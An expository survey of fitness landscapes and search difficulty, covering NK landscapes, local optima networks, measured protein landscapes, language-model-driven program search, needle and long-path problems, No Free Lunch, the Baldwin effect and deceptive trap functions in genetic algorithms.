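Both rows have four peaks, with heights 3, 5, 7 and 9. Suppose a search stuck on a peak can jump two places and keeps the result if it is higher. In the clustered row it can go from 3 to 5 to 7 to 9, so it reaches the top from any peak. In the scattered row, a search on the 7 stays there, because the only peak within reach is the 5.

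Researchers call the clustered arrangement a "big valley", a name that comes from problems where the aim is to minimise a cost. Good local optima lie near one another and near the best one, so a search can use the optima it has already found to decide where to look next. Ochoa and colleagues list several problems with this structure, including NK landscapes, the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities) and scheduling jobs on a line of machines. Near the best travelling salesman tour, however, the big valley breaks up into several funnels. A search can descend to the bottom of the wrong funnel and find a tour that is nearly optimal but arranged quite differently from the best one. Other researchers designed a crossover operator for this situation.

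In NK landscapes, higher peaks also tend to have larger basins. The basin of a peak is the set of strings from which a search that always takes the steepest uphill step ends on that peak. Ochoa and colleagues found a rank correlation above 0.8 between peak height and basin size at every K. A climb from a random start is therefore more likely to end on a good peak than on a poor one. But the basin of the highest peak shrinks roughly exponentially as K rises, and so does the chance of reaching that peak in a single climb.

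### Local optima networks

A local optima network is a map of only the peaks in a landscape and the moves between them. Each peak is a node, and an arrow from A to B gives the probability that a search leaving A ends up on B. Ochoa and colleagues use two kinds of arrow. Basin arrows measure how often a random flip from a point in A's basin lands in B's basin. Escape arrows measure how often a search reaches B after flipping up to D bits of A and climbing again.

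In the three-bit instance, the basin of 000 also contains 001, 010 and 100, and the other four strings belong to the basin of 111. A search at 000 that flips one bit and then climbs always returns to 000, but one that flips two bits always climbs to 111. The network therefore has an escape arrow from 000 at D = 2 but not at D = 1.

Ochoa and colleagues built these networks for landscapes with N = 18. The table's last column gives the length of the shortest route through the network to the best peak, averaged over the peaks. Length here is the expected number of attempts with D = 2. The correlations come from the approximate formula above.

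| K | Average number of peaks | Approximate r(1) | Attempts on the shortest route to the best peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 0.8 | 34 |
| 4 | 221 | 0.7 | 54 |
| 8 | 1,669 | 0.5 | 77 |
| 12 | 5,270 | 0.3 | 108 |
| 17 | 13,801 | 0.0 | 156 |

The number of peaks grows about 320-fold from top to bottom, while the shortest route grows less than fivefold. A real search doesn't know the shortest route, so its running time grows faster than the route lengths in the last column. Iterated local search climbs to a peak, flips two bits, climbs again and moves only if the new peak is higher. In tests, its running time still correlated strongly with the length of the shortest route, and a statistical model that combined several properties of the network explained about 85% of the variation in running time between landscapes. These landscapes are small, though, and building each network required scoring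 all 262,144 strings, so the method is more useful for explaining difficulty than for predicting it on a new problem.

The same researchers also mapped the quadratic assignment problem, in which facilities must be placed at locations so that heavy traffic travels short distances. With nine facilities, instances that resembled practical problems had about 13 local optima on average, compared with 137 for uniformly random ones. In other experiments, the realistic instances were easier for common search methods. But their optima fell into more sharply separated groups, so a search that starts in a poor group may need a bigger disturbance to escape.

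Plateaus also affect the number of local optima. In *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality*, Verel, Ochoa and Tomassini (2011) studied versions of the NK model in which many strings have equal fitness, either because a share of the contributions is zero or because contributions can take only a few values. They counted a connected plateau as one optimum if no string on it had a fitter neighbour. For a given K, landscapes with more ties had fewer local optima. They expect search to be easier on such landscapes because it can move between equally fit strings instead of stopping.

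### One peak and an exponentially long climb

A single peak doesn't guarantee a short climb. The previous section included a three-bit function that awards 4, 2 and 1 points for an even number of 1s in the first bit, the first two bits and all three. Its only peak is 000, with 7 points. The lowest string is 100, with 0 points, and one flip takes it straight to the peak. But a search that always accepts the smallest available improvement goes from 100 through

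101, 111, 110, 010, 011, 001 and 000,

gaining one point each time and visiting every string.

The same construction works for any length n, with weights that are powers of two, and the climb takes 2^n − 1 steps. For n = 100, that is more than 10^30 steps to reach a peak one flip from the start. Choosing uphill flips at random reaches this peak quickly, but random choice or steepest ascent can be very slow on other single-peaked landscapes, as the previous section reported.

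In 2019 Kaznatcheev proved that, in the NK model with K of 2 or more, finding even a local peak is among the hardest problems in a class called PLS. No known method solves these problems in polynomial time in the worst case. On the worst landscapes, an evolving population may therefore never get close enough to a local peak to be trapped there.

### Measured landscapes in biology

Biologists can now build and test nearly every variant of a short stretch of DNA. In 2023, Andrei Papkou and colleagues varied nine DNA letters in the gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the bacterium *Escherichia coli* needs in order to grow. They exposed the bacteria to trimethoprim, an antibiotic that blocks the enzyme. Four possible letters at nine positions make 262,144 variants, and the team measured the fitness of more than 260,000 of them. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured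 fitness landscapes* (2023) uses the experiment as an example of high ruggedness combined with high accessibility.

The landscape has 514 peaks. A random landscape of that size would have about 9,400, because each variant has 27 neighbours, so the real one is much smoother than random but still very rugged. Even so, the high peaks were easy to reach. A peak's adaptive basin is the set of variants from which some series of uphill steps leads to it, and Srivastava and colleagues describe essentially all the high peaks as sharing one very large adaptive basin. Adaptive basins can overlap, unlike the steepest-ascent basins above. In the three-bit NK instance, for example, a search at 100 can climb directly to 000 or go through 110 to 111. With this much overlap, a population can start almost anywhere and still reach a high peak, but which one it reaches depends on chance.

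Later work partly supports this picture. In 2024 a team led by Westmann found that the landscape of TetR, a bacterial protein that switches genes on and off, was also highly rugged and highly navigable. *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* cites a counterexample from the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifteen mutations separate the spike protein of the original Wuhan strain from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant, and they can occur in 15! (about 1.3 trillion) different orders. None of these direct routes was uphill all the way, because the intermediate proteins tended to bind less well to human cells. The result covers only binding and excludes routes that add a mutation and later undo it, so it doesn't rule out an uphill route for evolution.

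The DHFR result is also limited because it covers only nine positions in a gene hundreds of letters long, so no two variants differ by more than nine changes. Srivastava and colleagues add that populations may not follow uphill routes even where they exist. In two measured landscapes they discuss, populations tended to reach peaks with more accessible routes more often, but the relationship was irregular. Researchers also don't yet know which patterns of interaction make a landscape rugged while keeping its basins large, or how common such landscapes are in nature.

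Missing variants can make a landscape look much harder to climb than it is, which distorts comparisons between landscapes. In *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, Huang, Zhou and Li (2025) tested their measurements on artificial NK landscapes. Deleting half the variants cut the measured accessibility of the highest peak from 0.67 to 0.32 and the autocorrelation from 0.115 to 0.055, but barely changed the share of reciprocal sign epistasis. The DHFR data have very few gaps, which makes the finding of easy access more credible.

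### Program search with a language model as the operator

Since 2025 several groups have studied searches in which the candidates are computer programs and a language model makes the edits. The system prompts the model to change an existing program, scores the result and uses the better programs as starting points for more edits. Because a program has no natural list of one-step neighbours, its neighbours in this search are the programs the model is likely to write when prompted with it. Changing the model or the prompt therefore changes the landscape, just as changing the operator does for bit strings.

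In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded up to 2,000 programs per run on six tasks, using six language models that are now old, and linked each program to its parents. They describe the landscapes as rugged, with many peaks and no funnel towards one best region. When the goal was a rule of thumb for problems such as packing or routing, about 80% of programs scored within the best fifth of the range. But 98% were far from the best when the goal was a formula that fits bacterial growth data, and small changes to a formula often changed its score a lot.

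The evidence for ruggedness is weaker than the description suggests, because it comes from plots rather than an autocorrelation or a count of peaks. On the travelling salesman task, a program had only about two to five links on average. With so few tries per program, a program can look like a peak because the search hasn't yet made an edit that would improve it.

*SAGE* (2026) comes closer to a direct measurement, though for prompts, not programs. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers and measures the distance between lists instead of counting edits. The standard estimate of autocorrelation gave spurious negative values, because prompts that share a strategy cluster together and each cluster has its own typical accuracy. *SAGE* therefore fits a curve that decays with distance and cannot go below zero. Program search has a similar problem if different algorithms form separate clusters.

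Indirect evidence suggests that a language model makes the landscape smoother over a single step but limits the search to a small part of it. The best evidence for the smoothing comes from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 121 runs of four systems on mathematical and competitive programming tasks. At each of 36 points where a run had found a new best program, the researchers gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but typically all ten ran, and the median score was 76% of the original's. Programs generated from the same parent thus tend to have related scores. Some decline was to be expected, since the researchers had picked the most successful edits. The landscape still has cliffs, since half of the new versions of one program failed when the system tried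 to score them.

A search can look trapped even on a smooth landscape if its mutation operator keeps returning to the same few forms. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection and let a language model edit a small program 300 times in a row, keeping every valid result. They reduced each program to its skeleton, which preserves the control structure and ignores details such as left or right. In 87% of 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, and many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Ordinary random mutation, which replaces a randomly chosen part of the program, produced about 143 skeletons on average. Since there was no fitness function, the model's repetition came from the operator and not from peaks that trapped the search.

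Pelleriti and colleagues found similar repetition in searches that do use selection. About 30% of the lines of code that the systems added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Although each run had 100 iterations, the path from the starting program to the final best one had a median of only six edits on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks.

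Much of the late progress on mathematical tasks also came from improvements that didn't require new code structure. The researchers took programs from the middle of a run and applied Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning numerical settings in few trials, to the constants in the code. With 24 trials, it matched or beat the run's final result for 13 of 15 programs. In one geometry task, the run had reached a score of 0.521, and tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. Within a fixed program structure, those landscapes were therefore smooth enough for an ordinary tuning method.

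Changing the prompt can widen the search's steps. In the experiment by Gurkan and colleagues, prompting for "exploratory modifications" produced about 140 skeletons per chain, while prompting for a small mutation produced fewer than two. Model versions that reason before they answer also produced more variety than those that don't. van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, compared six ways of evolving optimisation algorithms with a language model. The best kept a single program, replaced it only when a new one scored higher, and mixed requests to refine and simplify it with requests for something entirely different. This resembles iterated local search, which uses small steps to climb and large ones to escape local optima. The sample was small, with five runs of 100 programs per method.

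The search method may matter less than the set of programs it can reach. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds that two simple baselines match or beat popular, more complex systems on mathematical bounds, agent design, optimisation heuristics and machine learning competitions. On the mathematical bounds, simple and complex methods performed about equally well when they had the same search space, and expanding that space improved all of them.

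## How hard is a problem with no trail to the solution, or with only one?

A rugged landscape gives a search many slopes to follow, but most lead to the wrong peak. Other landscapes have few slopes. Fitness may be the same everywhere except at the solution, or it may rise along only one route. If there is no trail, the search takes enormously long, which is easy to prove. A problem with one trail can be easy or practically impossible, depending on how many bits the search must get right before fitness rises and how many such steps it needs.

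### The needle in a haystack

The needle function gives one string a fitness of 1 and every other string a fitness of 0. Suppose the needle is equally likely to be any of the N = 2^n strings of n bits. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, prove what it costs to find it:

1. Every test before the successful one returns 0, so the search learns only that the tested string is not the needle.
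2. After m failures, the needle is equally likely to be any of the N − m untested strings, so no choice of the next string is better than another.
3. A search that never repeats a string therefore finds the needle on its first, second or Nth test with the same probability, 1/N.
4. The average number of tests is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2, or 2^(n−1) + 1/2.

That is 512.5 tests for n = 10 and 524,288.5 for n = 20. Random guessing with repeats takes about twice as many, 2^n on average. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the same result for any finite set of candidates. No other problem on the same set requires more tests on average with the best possible method, because a search can always ignore the scores and test the candidates in random order.

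The scoring rule can turn a problem into a needle. Droste and colleagues consider finding the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others, where a candidate is a tree of links and its score is the total length of its routes. If the links of one tree have length 1 and all other links are impassable, every other tree has an infinite total, and the problem is a needle. With 10 points there are 100 million trees, so the search needs about 50 million tests. If the scoring rule gives the length of each of the nine routes separately, 17 tests are enough. An agent that gets a reward only after a complete correct sequence of actions, as with a combination lock, faces a similar problem.

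### No Free Lunch

In 1995 David Wolpert and William Macready announced a theorem, known as No Free Lunch, under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average. Radcliffe and Surry (1995), in *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms*, prove a general form of it, which holds under three conditions:

- The algorithms never test the same candidate twice.
- The average gives equal weight to every possible fitness function, or to every function in a set that stays the same when someone shuffles the fitness values among the candidates.
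- The measure of performance depends only on the sequence of fitness values the algorithm sees, such as the number of tests before the best one. Computing time does not count.

Their smallest example has three candidates that can each score 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. The table adapts it to maximisation. Each algorithm tests the candidates in a fixed order, and the entries show how many tests it needs to reach a highest-scoring candidate.

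| Scores of candidates 1, 2, 3 | A (order 1, 2, 3) | B (order 2, 3, 1) | C (order 3, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The rows with a single 1 are the three needle functions. Shuffling the scores of a needle function gives another needle function, so the theorem holds for these three rows by themselves, and each algorithm averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 tests on them. The algorithms are equal only on average. Across the whole table, B needs fewer tests than A on three functions and more on two. C has the same advantage over B, and A has it over C.

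Hill climbing can still be useful in practice, because the theorem's second condition rarely holds for the problems people want to solve. For example, the OneMax functions score a string by how many bits match a target. Shuffling their scores arbitrarily among the strings destroys the relation between neighbours, so the set is not closed under shuffling and some algorithms are better on it than others. Radcliffe and Surry conclude that a search gains its advantage from knowledge of the problem class, built into the representation and the operators.

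Real-world problems probably have shorter descriptions than random tables of scores, but a preference for simple functions doesn't rule out needle functions. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that needle functions have short descriptions too. Specifying one on 20-bit strings takes 20 bits for the position plus a fixed amount for the rule, while a typical random function with scores of 0 and 1 takes more than a million bits.

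Most practical algorithms violate the first condition because they do not remember everything they have tested. This can make them much slower than testing every candidate once. Hwang and colleagues cite functions on which the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs on the order of n^n steps, while a complete search needs 2^n. For n = 10, ignoring constant factors, that is 10 billion steps compared with 1,024.

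### Plateaus with more than one exit

The needle function is an extreme plateau, with a single exit. Real plateaus often have many exits, and the cost falls quickly as their number grows. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) gives an exact formula for a wider target, in which reaching any string within k bits of the all-1s string counts as success. Randomized local search accepts every flip on flat ground, so its number of 1s wanders at random. Moving from j ones to j + 1 takes, on average,

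(number of strings with at most j ones) / (number of ways to choose j of n − 1 positions)

steps, and the total cost is the sum of these waits. For n = 10 and a start with five 1s, the formula gives:

| k | Strings that count as success | Steps of randomized local search | Random guesses, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,178 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 11 | 155 | 93 |
| 2 | 56 | 42 | 18 |
| 3 | 176 | 15 | 6 |

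In every row, guessing is faster than taking small steps. For k = 0, the move from nine 1s to ten takes 1,023 of the 1,178 steps, because nine out of ten flips at that point lead away from the target.

Small steps help when a plateau lies partway up a hill, because random guessing would lose the fitness already gained. Smith, Husbands and O'Shea, in *Characterising Fitness Landscapes Through Evolvability*, compare three landscapes, each with a lower and a higher peak. If the ground between the peaks is low, a population on the lower peak has difficulty leaving. If a single level path joins them, the population eventually finds it, and if a broad plateau joins them, it crosses easily.

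A graph of fitness over time looks the same for a population drifting across a plateau and one stuck on a peak. Smith and colleagues give two ways to tell them apart. A drifting population keeps moving through the space of candidates, and it keeps producing new kinds of offspring. They also cite Adrian Thompson's experiment on evolving circuits for speech recognition. Thompson tried every mutation of the circuits at the start of a plateau and none raised fitness, so the drift was a necessary part of the search. The autocorrelation measure from the previous section would miss this, because in one version of the NK model it stays the same no matter how many ties the landscape contains.

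### Learning that turns a needle into a slope

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes a well-known simulation in which evolution can find a needle in a haystack because each organism learns during its life. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one wiring of the network raises fitness. One gene controls each connection. A 1 makes the connection present, a 0 makes it absent, and a ? leaves it to a switch. On each learning trial the organism sets all its switches at random, and it stops if this produces the good network. Its offspring inherit the ?s, not the settings it found.

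Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the parameters. There are 1,000 organisms with up to 1,000 learning trials each, and the genes start as 25% 1s, 25% 0s and 50% ?s. If the good network has every connection, an organism with twenty 1s has a fitness of 20. An organism that learns the good network on trial g has a fitness of

1 + 19 · (1 − g/1,000),

and all others have a fitness of 1, including every organism with a 0 anywhere. The next generation comes from one-point crossover between parents chosen in proportion to fitness, without mutation.

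An organism with Q switches and no wrong genes succeeds on each trial with probability 1/2^Q. Its average fitness follows from the formula:

| Number of ? genes (the rest are 1s) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fitness with learning | 20 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 1.01 |
| Fitness without learning | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Learning thus surrounds the needle with a slope that selection can climb. A random starting organism has no wrong genes with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, so about three of the first 1,000 are on the slope. Hinton and Nowlan report that their populations found the good network after producing far fewer than 2^20 organisms, while evolution without learning never solved the problem. Learning also helped to preserve the good network once it was found. Without learning, mating with a different organism usually broke up the combination,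 so an organism with the good network had on average less than one good offspring.

If each learning trial counts as an evaluation, the simulation does not beat the needle bound, because one generation can use up to a million trials and there are only 1,048,576 possible networks. Learning still helps because, as Hinton and Nowlan argued, a trial uses far fewer resources than producing a new organism. The speed of learning also gives selection a graded score.

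The original runs tested the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that organisms first have to learn can later become innate. The main later criticism, from Fontanari and Santos, is that the graphs from those runs show only that selection favours learning, because many ?s remained in the population. In one of their own runs with the same settings, every organism had a ? at one position by generation 91, after which none could be born with the full solution.

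They therefore ran the model between 100,000 and 100 million times per setting, until the population was uniform or the innate solution had become impossible. With learning, the innate solution took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. Without learning, they estimate that it would take over in about 9 in 100 million runs, extrapolating from runs that started with more correct genes. Learning therefore raised the chance of the innate solution taking over about a millionfold, but it lowers that chance when ?s are rare at the start.

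Too much learning is also a problem, because an organism that learns quickly is almost as fit as one born with the solution (see the left side of the table). An innate solution was most likely at about 2^(0.4 · 20) = 256 trials, not 1,000. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, found something similar on a pattern recognition task, where evolution was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. Longer needles remain hard. To keep the chance of success constant, Fontanari and Santos had to hold N^5/2^L fixed, where N is the population size and L is the number of genes, so every five extra genes require twice the population.

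The effect can occur even in organisms that cannot tell when they have succeeded. In *A Minimal Developmental Model Can Increase Evolvability in Soft Robots*, Kriegman, Cheney and colleagues (2017) evolved simulated robots made of 48 soft blocks and scored them on how far they moved. Some robots kept one shape. In others, the blocks grew or shrank steadily over an eight-second life, without responding to feedback. The changing robots passed through a range of shapes, so they were more likely to move at all, and after 2,000 generations the best of them were significantly faster. Over the generations, their descendants tended to change less and stay close to a good shape. The researchers used large mutations to make the search hard, so the benefit may be smaller on an easier version of the task. Hinton and Nowlan likewise acknowledged that the effect matters little where the landscape already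 has good hills to climb.

### LeadingOnes, a single trail of single steps

LeadingOnes scores a string by the number of 1s before its first 0. The string 110111 scores 2, and its last three 1s don't add to the score. Flipping a single bit raises the score only if that bit is the first 0, so the search must settle the bits in order from left to right.

The average cost of randomized local search takes three steps to work out:

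1. Each step flips the first 0 with probability 1/n, so an improvement takes n steps on average.
2. The bits to the right of the first 0 do not affect the score, so they stay random. When the search gets to a position, the bit there is already 1 half of the time.
3. The search therefore has to wait for n/2 positions on average, at n steps each, which gives n²/2 in total.

For n = 100 that is 5,000 steps. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm must also keep the leading 1s unchanged when it flips the first 0, so by the same reasoning it takes about 8,570 steps. Its number of steps is also of order n².

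A search that knew the scoring rule could do much better. A score of i means that the first i bits are right and the next one is wrong. The search can flip that bit, choose all later bits at random and gain two positions per test on average, so it needs about n/2 tests, or 50 for n = 100. Droste and colleagues prove that no method can do appreciably better when the score measures agreement with a hidden string. But if the order of the positions is also hidden, *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* (2016) gives a lower bound of order n² for searches that keep a single string and never accept a worse one.

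### Paths too long to climb

LeadingOnes has at most n improvements to make. The exponentially long climb in the previous section had far more, but only for a search that always took the smallest one. Horn, Goldberg and Deb (1994), in *Long path problems*, built a path that is exponentially long for every search that flips one bit at a time, because each string on it except the last has only one fitter neighbour. Their construction starts with the one-bit path 0, 1 and adds two bits at a time. It puts 00 in front of every string on the old path, then puts 11 in front of the same strings in reverse order, and joins the halves with a bridge, which is 01 followed by the old path's last string. With three bits the path is

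000, 001, 011, 111, 110,

and with five bits it is

00000, 00001, 00011, 00111, 00110, 01110, 11110, 11111, 11011, 11001, 11000.

Fitness rises by one at each string along the path. Strings off the path score lower than any string on it, and score higher the fewer 1s they contain, so a search that starts from one of them reaches the path, either at its start or further along. Every string except the last on the path has a fitter neighbour, so the landscape has one peak. But the path contains 3 · 2^((n−1)/2) − 1 strings, or about 1.7 × 10^15 for n = 99, and a search that starts at the all-0s string and flips one bit at a time must visit all of them.

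The path is so regular that larger mutations can skip most of it. In the five-bit example, flipping the first two bits of 00000 gives 11000, the peak itself, and flipping the first two bits of 00011 jumps from the third string to the ninth. Rudolph's *How Mutation and Selection Solve Long Path Problems in Polynomial Expected Time* uses these jumps to bound the average number of steps the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs. The algorithm flips two particular bits and no others with a probability of at least 1/(en²), so a given jump takes at most en² steps on average. At most one jump is needed for each of (n − 1)/2 pairs of bits, so the bound is of order n³. For n = 99 it is roughly 1.3 million steps, instead of 10^15 or more. In Rudolph's simulations the average was about a third of the bound. Horn and colleagues had already found, in early experiments, that a genetic algorithm using only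 crossover beat hill climbers on such a path.

Rudolph then made the shortcuts harder to find by adding k bits at a time, so that a jump requires k particular flips at once. *On the Effect of Connectedness for Biobjective Multiple and Long Path Problems* (2012) gives the length of this path as (k + 1) · 2^((n−1)/k) − k + 1. A larger k makes the path shorter but the jumps rarer. For n = 101 and k = 10, the path has 11,255 strings, and a search can follow it in about three million steps. For n = 10,001 and k = 100, the path has about 10^32 strings, and a jump requires flipping 100 particular bits at once. Droste and colleagues proved in 1998 that the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs exponential time on this path when k is the square root of n − 1. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) extends the lower bound to other values of k. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made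 Easy* (2021) notes that the extended bound is informative only when k is at least about √(n/log n).

Droste and colleagues show that even a cleverer algorithm cannot always find shortcuts, using a path with no regular structure. The path starts at the all-1s string and continues by flipping a randomly chosen bit each time, with any loops cut out. Strings off the path are scored by their number of 1s, which leads the search to the start. Even a method with unlimited memory and computing time needs a number of tests close to the length of the path, which can grow almost exponentially with n. The common claim that single-peaked functions are easy for evolutionary search therefore holds only if the number of distinct fitness values is small.

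### Five mutations and 120 orders

Biologists have measured how many routes are open in a real case. Five mutations in the gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics, together make bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. The mutations can occur in 5! = 120 orders. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) built all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured the resistance of each. Only 18 of the 120 orders were passable, meaning that every step raised resistance.

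Most of the possible orders fail at the first step. Only two of the five mutations, G238S and E104K, raise resistance in the original enzyme, so the 72 orders that start with one of the other three fail immediately. Another 30 fail later. They fail because four of the five mutations help only in some combinations, which is called sign epistasis. For example, M182T, which stabilises the enzyme, is useless or slightly harmful on its own but raises resistance about 23-fold once G238S is present. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down the drug but less stable and more likely to clump.

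The 18 passable orders are not equally likely. If every helpful mutation has the same chance of spreading next, four of the orders account for half of all outcomes. If, more realistically, mutations with larger effects are more likely to spread, two account for half. Weinreich and colleagues infer that if a protein's evolution started over, it might repeat itself to a surprising degree.

With 18 passable orders, the measured landscape is much easier to climb than a random one, though it falls well short of the 120 it would have without sign epistasis. If fitness values were random and the combination with all five mutations were the best, the five combinations before it along any given order would be in rising order of fitness with probability 1/120, so on average one of the 120 orders would be passable. Even if the starting combination were also the worst, the average would be only five.

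The count also depends on what the study left out. It treats a mutation with no measurable effect as impossible, although such mutations can spread by drift. It covers only five mutations and one drug, and it excludes gene transfer between bacteria and routes that add a mutation and later remove it. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports that indirect routes make adaptation easier in another protein, though a few routes accounted for most of the probability there too. Papkou and colleagues (2023) measured the much larger DHFR landscape from the previous section in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* and found many uphill routes to its highest peaks. So the share of passable orders among five chosen mutations is a poor guide to how accessible a whole landscape is.

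### When a single route guides the search

The number of routes to the solution matters less than one might expect. In OneMax, the bits can become 1 in any order, which for n = 100 means about 10^158 orders, while LeadingOnes allows only one. Yet randomized local search takes 5,000 steps on LeadingOnes and 449 on OneMax, a factor of only about 11. Each correct flip on the single route still raises the score, and the search has only 100 possible flips to choose from.

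The size of the steps has a much stronger effect. Suppose a 20-bit string scores one point for each complete block of b correct bits, counted from the left, and a search that knows the blocks solves them one at a time, never trying the same setting twice. Each block takes (2^b + 1)/2 tests on average.

| Bits per block | Number of blocks | Average tests in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 66 |
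| 10 | 2 | 1,025 |
| 20 | 1 | 524,288.5 |

The first row is a version of LeadingOnes and the last is the needle. Search time grows in proportion to the number of steps but exponentially with the number of bits in each step. Leap complexity describes the same dependence for neural networks.

A narrow route blocks a search if the search cannot get onto it. In the long path problem, strings off the path score higher the fewer 1s they have, so a search starting anywhere reaches the path. If those strings all scored the same, a random guess would hit the path with probability about 3 × 10^−15 for n = 99, and finding it would be a needle-in-a-haystack problem.

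Closed routes do not block a search if a helpful step is always available. In the beta-lactamase landscape, every combination except the best has at least one mutation that raises resistance, so a population that takes any helpful mutation eventually reaches the top despite the 102 impassable orders. The closed routes do leave it with fewer helpful mutations to wait for. After G238S and E104K, for example, only A42G raises resistance further, so the population has to wait for it.

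## What makes a problem deceptive, and is deception what makes it hard?

A problem is deceptive when following its scores leads a search away from the best candidate, much as a reward can lead an agent away from the behaviour that would earn it most. On a needle-in-a-haystack problem, by contrast, the scores give no information about where the solution is. Around 1990 many researchers thought deception was the main reason genetic algorithms fail, and some thought it was the only one. Deceptive functions can defeat simple searches, but some are easy, and many hard problems are not deceptive.

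### From Bethke's construction to Goldberg's three-bit function

Bethke suggested that a function is easy for a genetic algorithm if its Walsh coefficients shrink quickly as their order increases. He also used the coefficients to build functions that mislead the algorithm. He chose the low-order terms so that short schemata favour one kind of string, and the high-order terms so that the best string is a different kind.

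Liepins and Vose (1991), in *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, restate his recipe: set every single-bit coefficient to 1, set all coefficients of one higher odd order to the same sufficiently negative number, and leave the rest at zero. On four bits, take −4 for the three-bit terms and add 12 to every score to avoid negative values. The score then depends only on the number of 1s:

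| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 22 | 12 | 2 | 24 |

The best string is 1111, but strings that start with 0 average 13 and strings that start with 1 average 11. If * stands for either bit, 00** averages 14, 01** averages 12 and 11** averages 10. For any one or two positions, strings with 0s there have the highest average, even though 0000 has the lowest score.

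David Goldberg introduced the term "deception" in 1987 and looked for the smallest case, the minimal deceptive problem, which has two bits. For example, 00, 01, 10 and 11 might score 7, 9, 0 and 10. The best string, 11, starts with 1, but strings that start with 0 average 8 and strings that start with 1 average 5, so the first position is misleading. The second position correctly favors 1, since strings ending in 1 average 9.5 and strings ending in 0 average 3.5. Both positions can't be misleading when 11 is best. That would require f(00) + f(01) > f(10) + f(11) and f(00) + f(10) > f(01) + f(11), and adding the two inequalities gives f(00) > f(11), a contradiction.

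In this example, the misleading average soon stops mattering. If a large population starts with equal shares of the four strings and changes only through fitness-proportional selection, the share of strings that start with 1 drops from 50% to 38% in the first generation, then rises to 43%, 48% and 53% in the next three. It rises because 10 disappears in the first generation and 11 outscores both remaining strings.

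With three bits every position can mislead. Goldberg's function is:

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The schema 0** covers the first four strings, so its average is (28 + 26 + 22 + 0)/4 = 19, and 1** averages (14 + 0 + 0 + 30)/4 = 11. In the second position 0 beats 1 by 17 to 13, and in the third by 16 to 14. The two-bit comparisons come out the same way:

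| Fixed positions | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 27 | 11 | 7 | 15 |
| First and third | 25 | 13 | 7 | 15 |
| Second and third | 21 | 13 | 11 | 15 |

So all six comparisons favour 0s, although 111 is the best string. The Walsh expansion shows why:

f = 15 + 4s_1 + 2s_2 + s_3 + 6s_1s_2 + 5s_1s_3 + 3s_2s_3 − 8s_1s_2s_3.

Without the last term, 000 would score 36 and 111 would score 22. The last term subtracts 8 from 000 and adds 8 to 111, which reverses their order. But a three-bit term cancels out of the average of any schema that leaves a position free, so its effect appears only when the algorithm compares complete strings.

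A function is fully deceptive when every comparison of averages that fixes fewer bits than the full string leads away from the best string. Each one-bit comparison then favours the wrong bit, so the string made of these bits, called the deceptive attractor, is the complement of the best string. Liepins and Vose prove that some classes of function contain no deception. These include linear functions, in which every bit contributes separately, and functions in which each bit's own effect always outweighs its interactions with other bits.

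### Trap functions

David Ackley's trap functions are the most common deceptive test problems. The score depends only on the number of 1s. It falls steadily as 1s are added, up to some point, and then rises to a higher value at the all-1s string. Yang, in *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search*, gives a four-bit example:

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
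| Score | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

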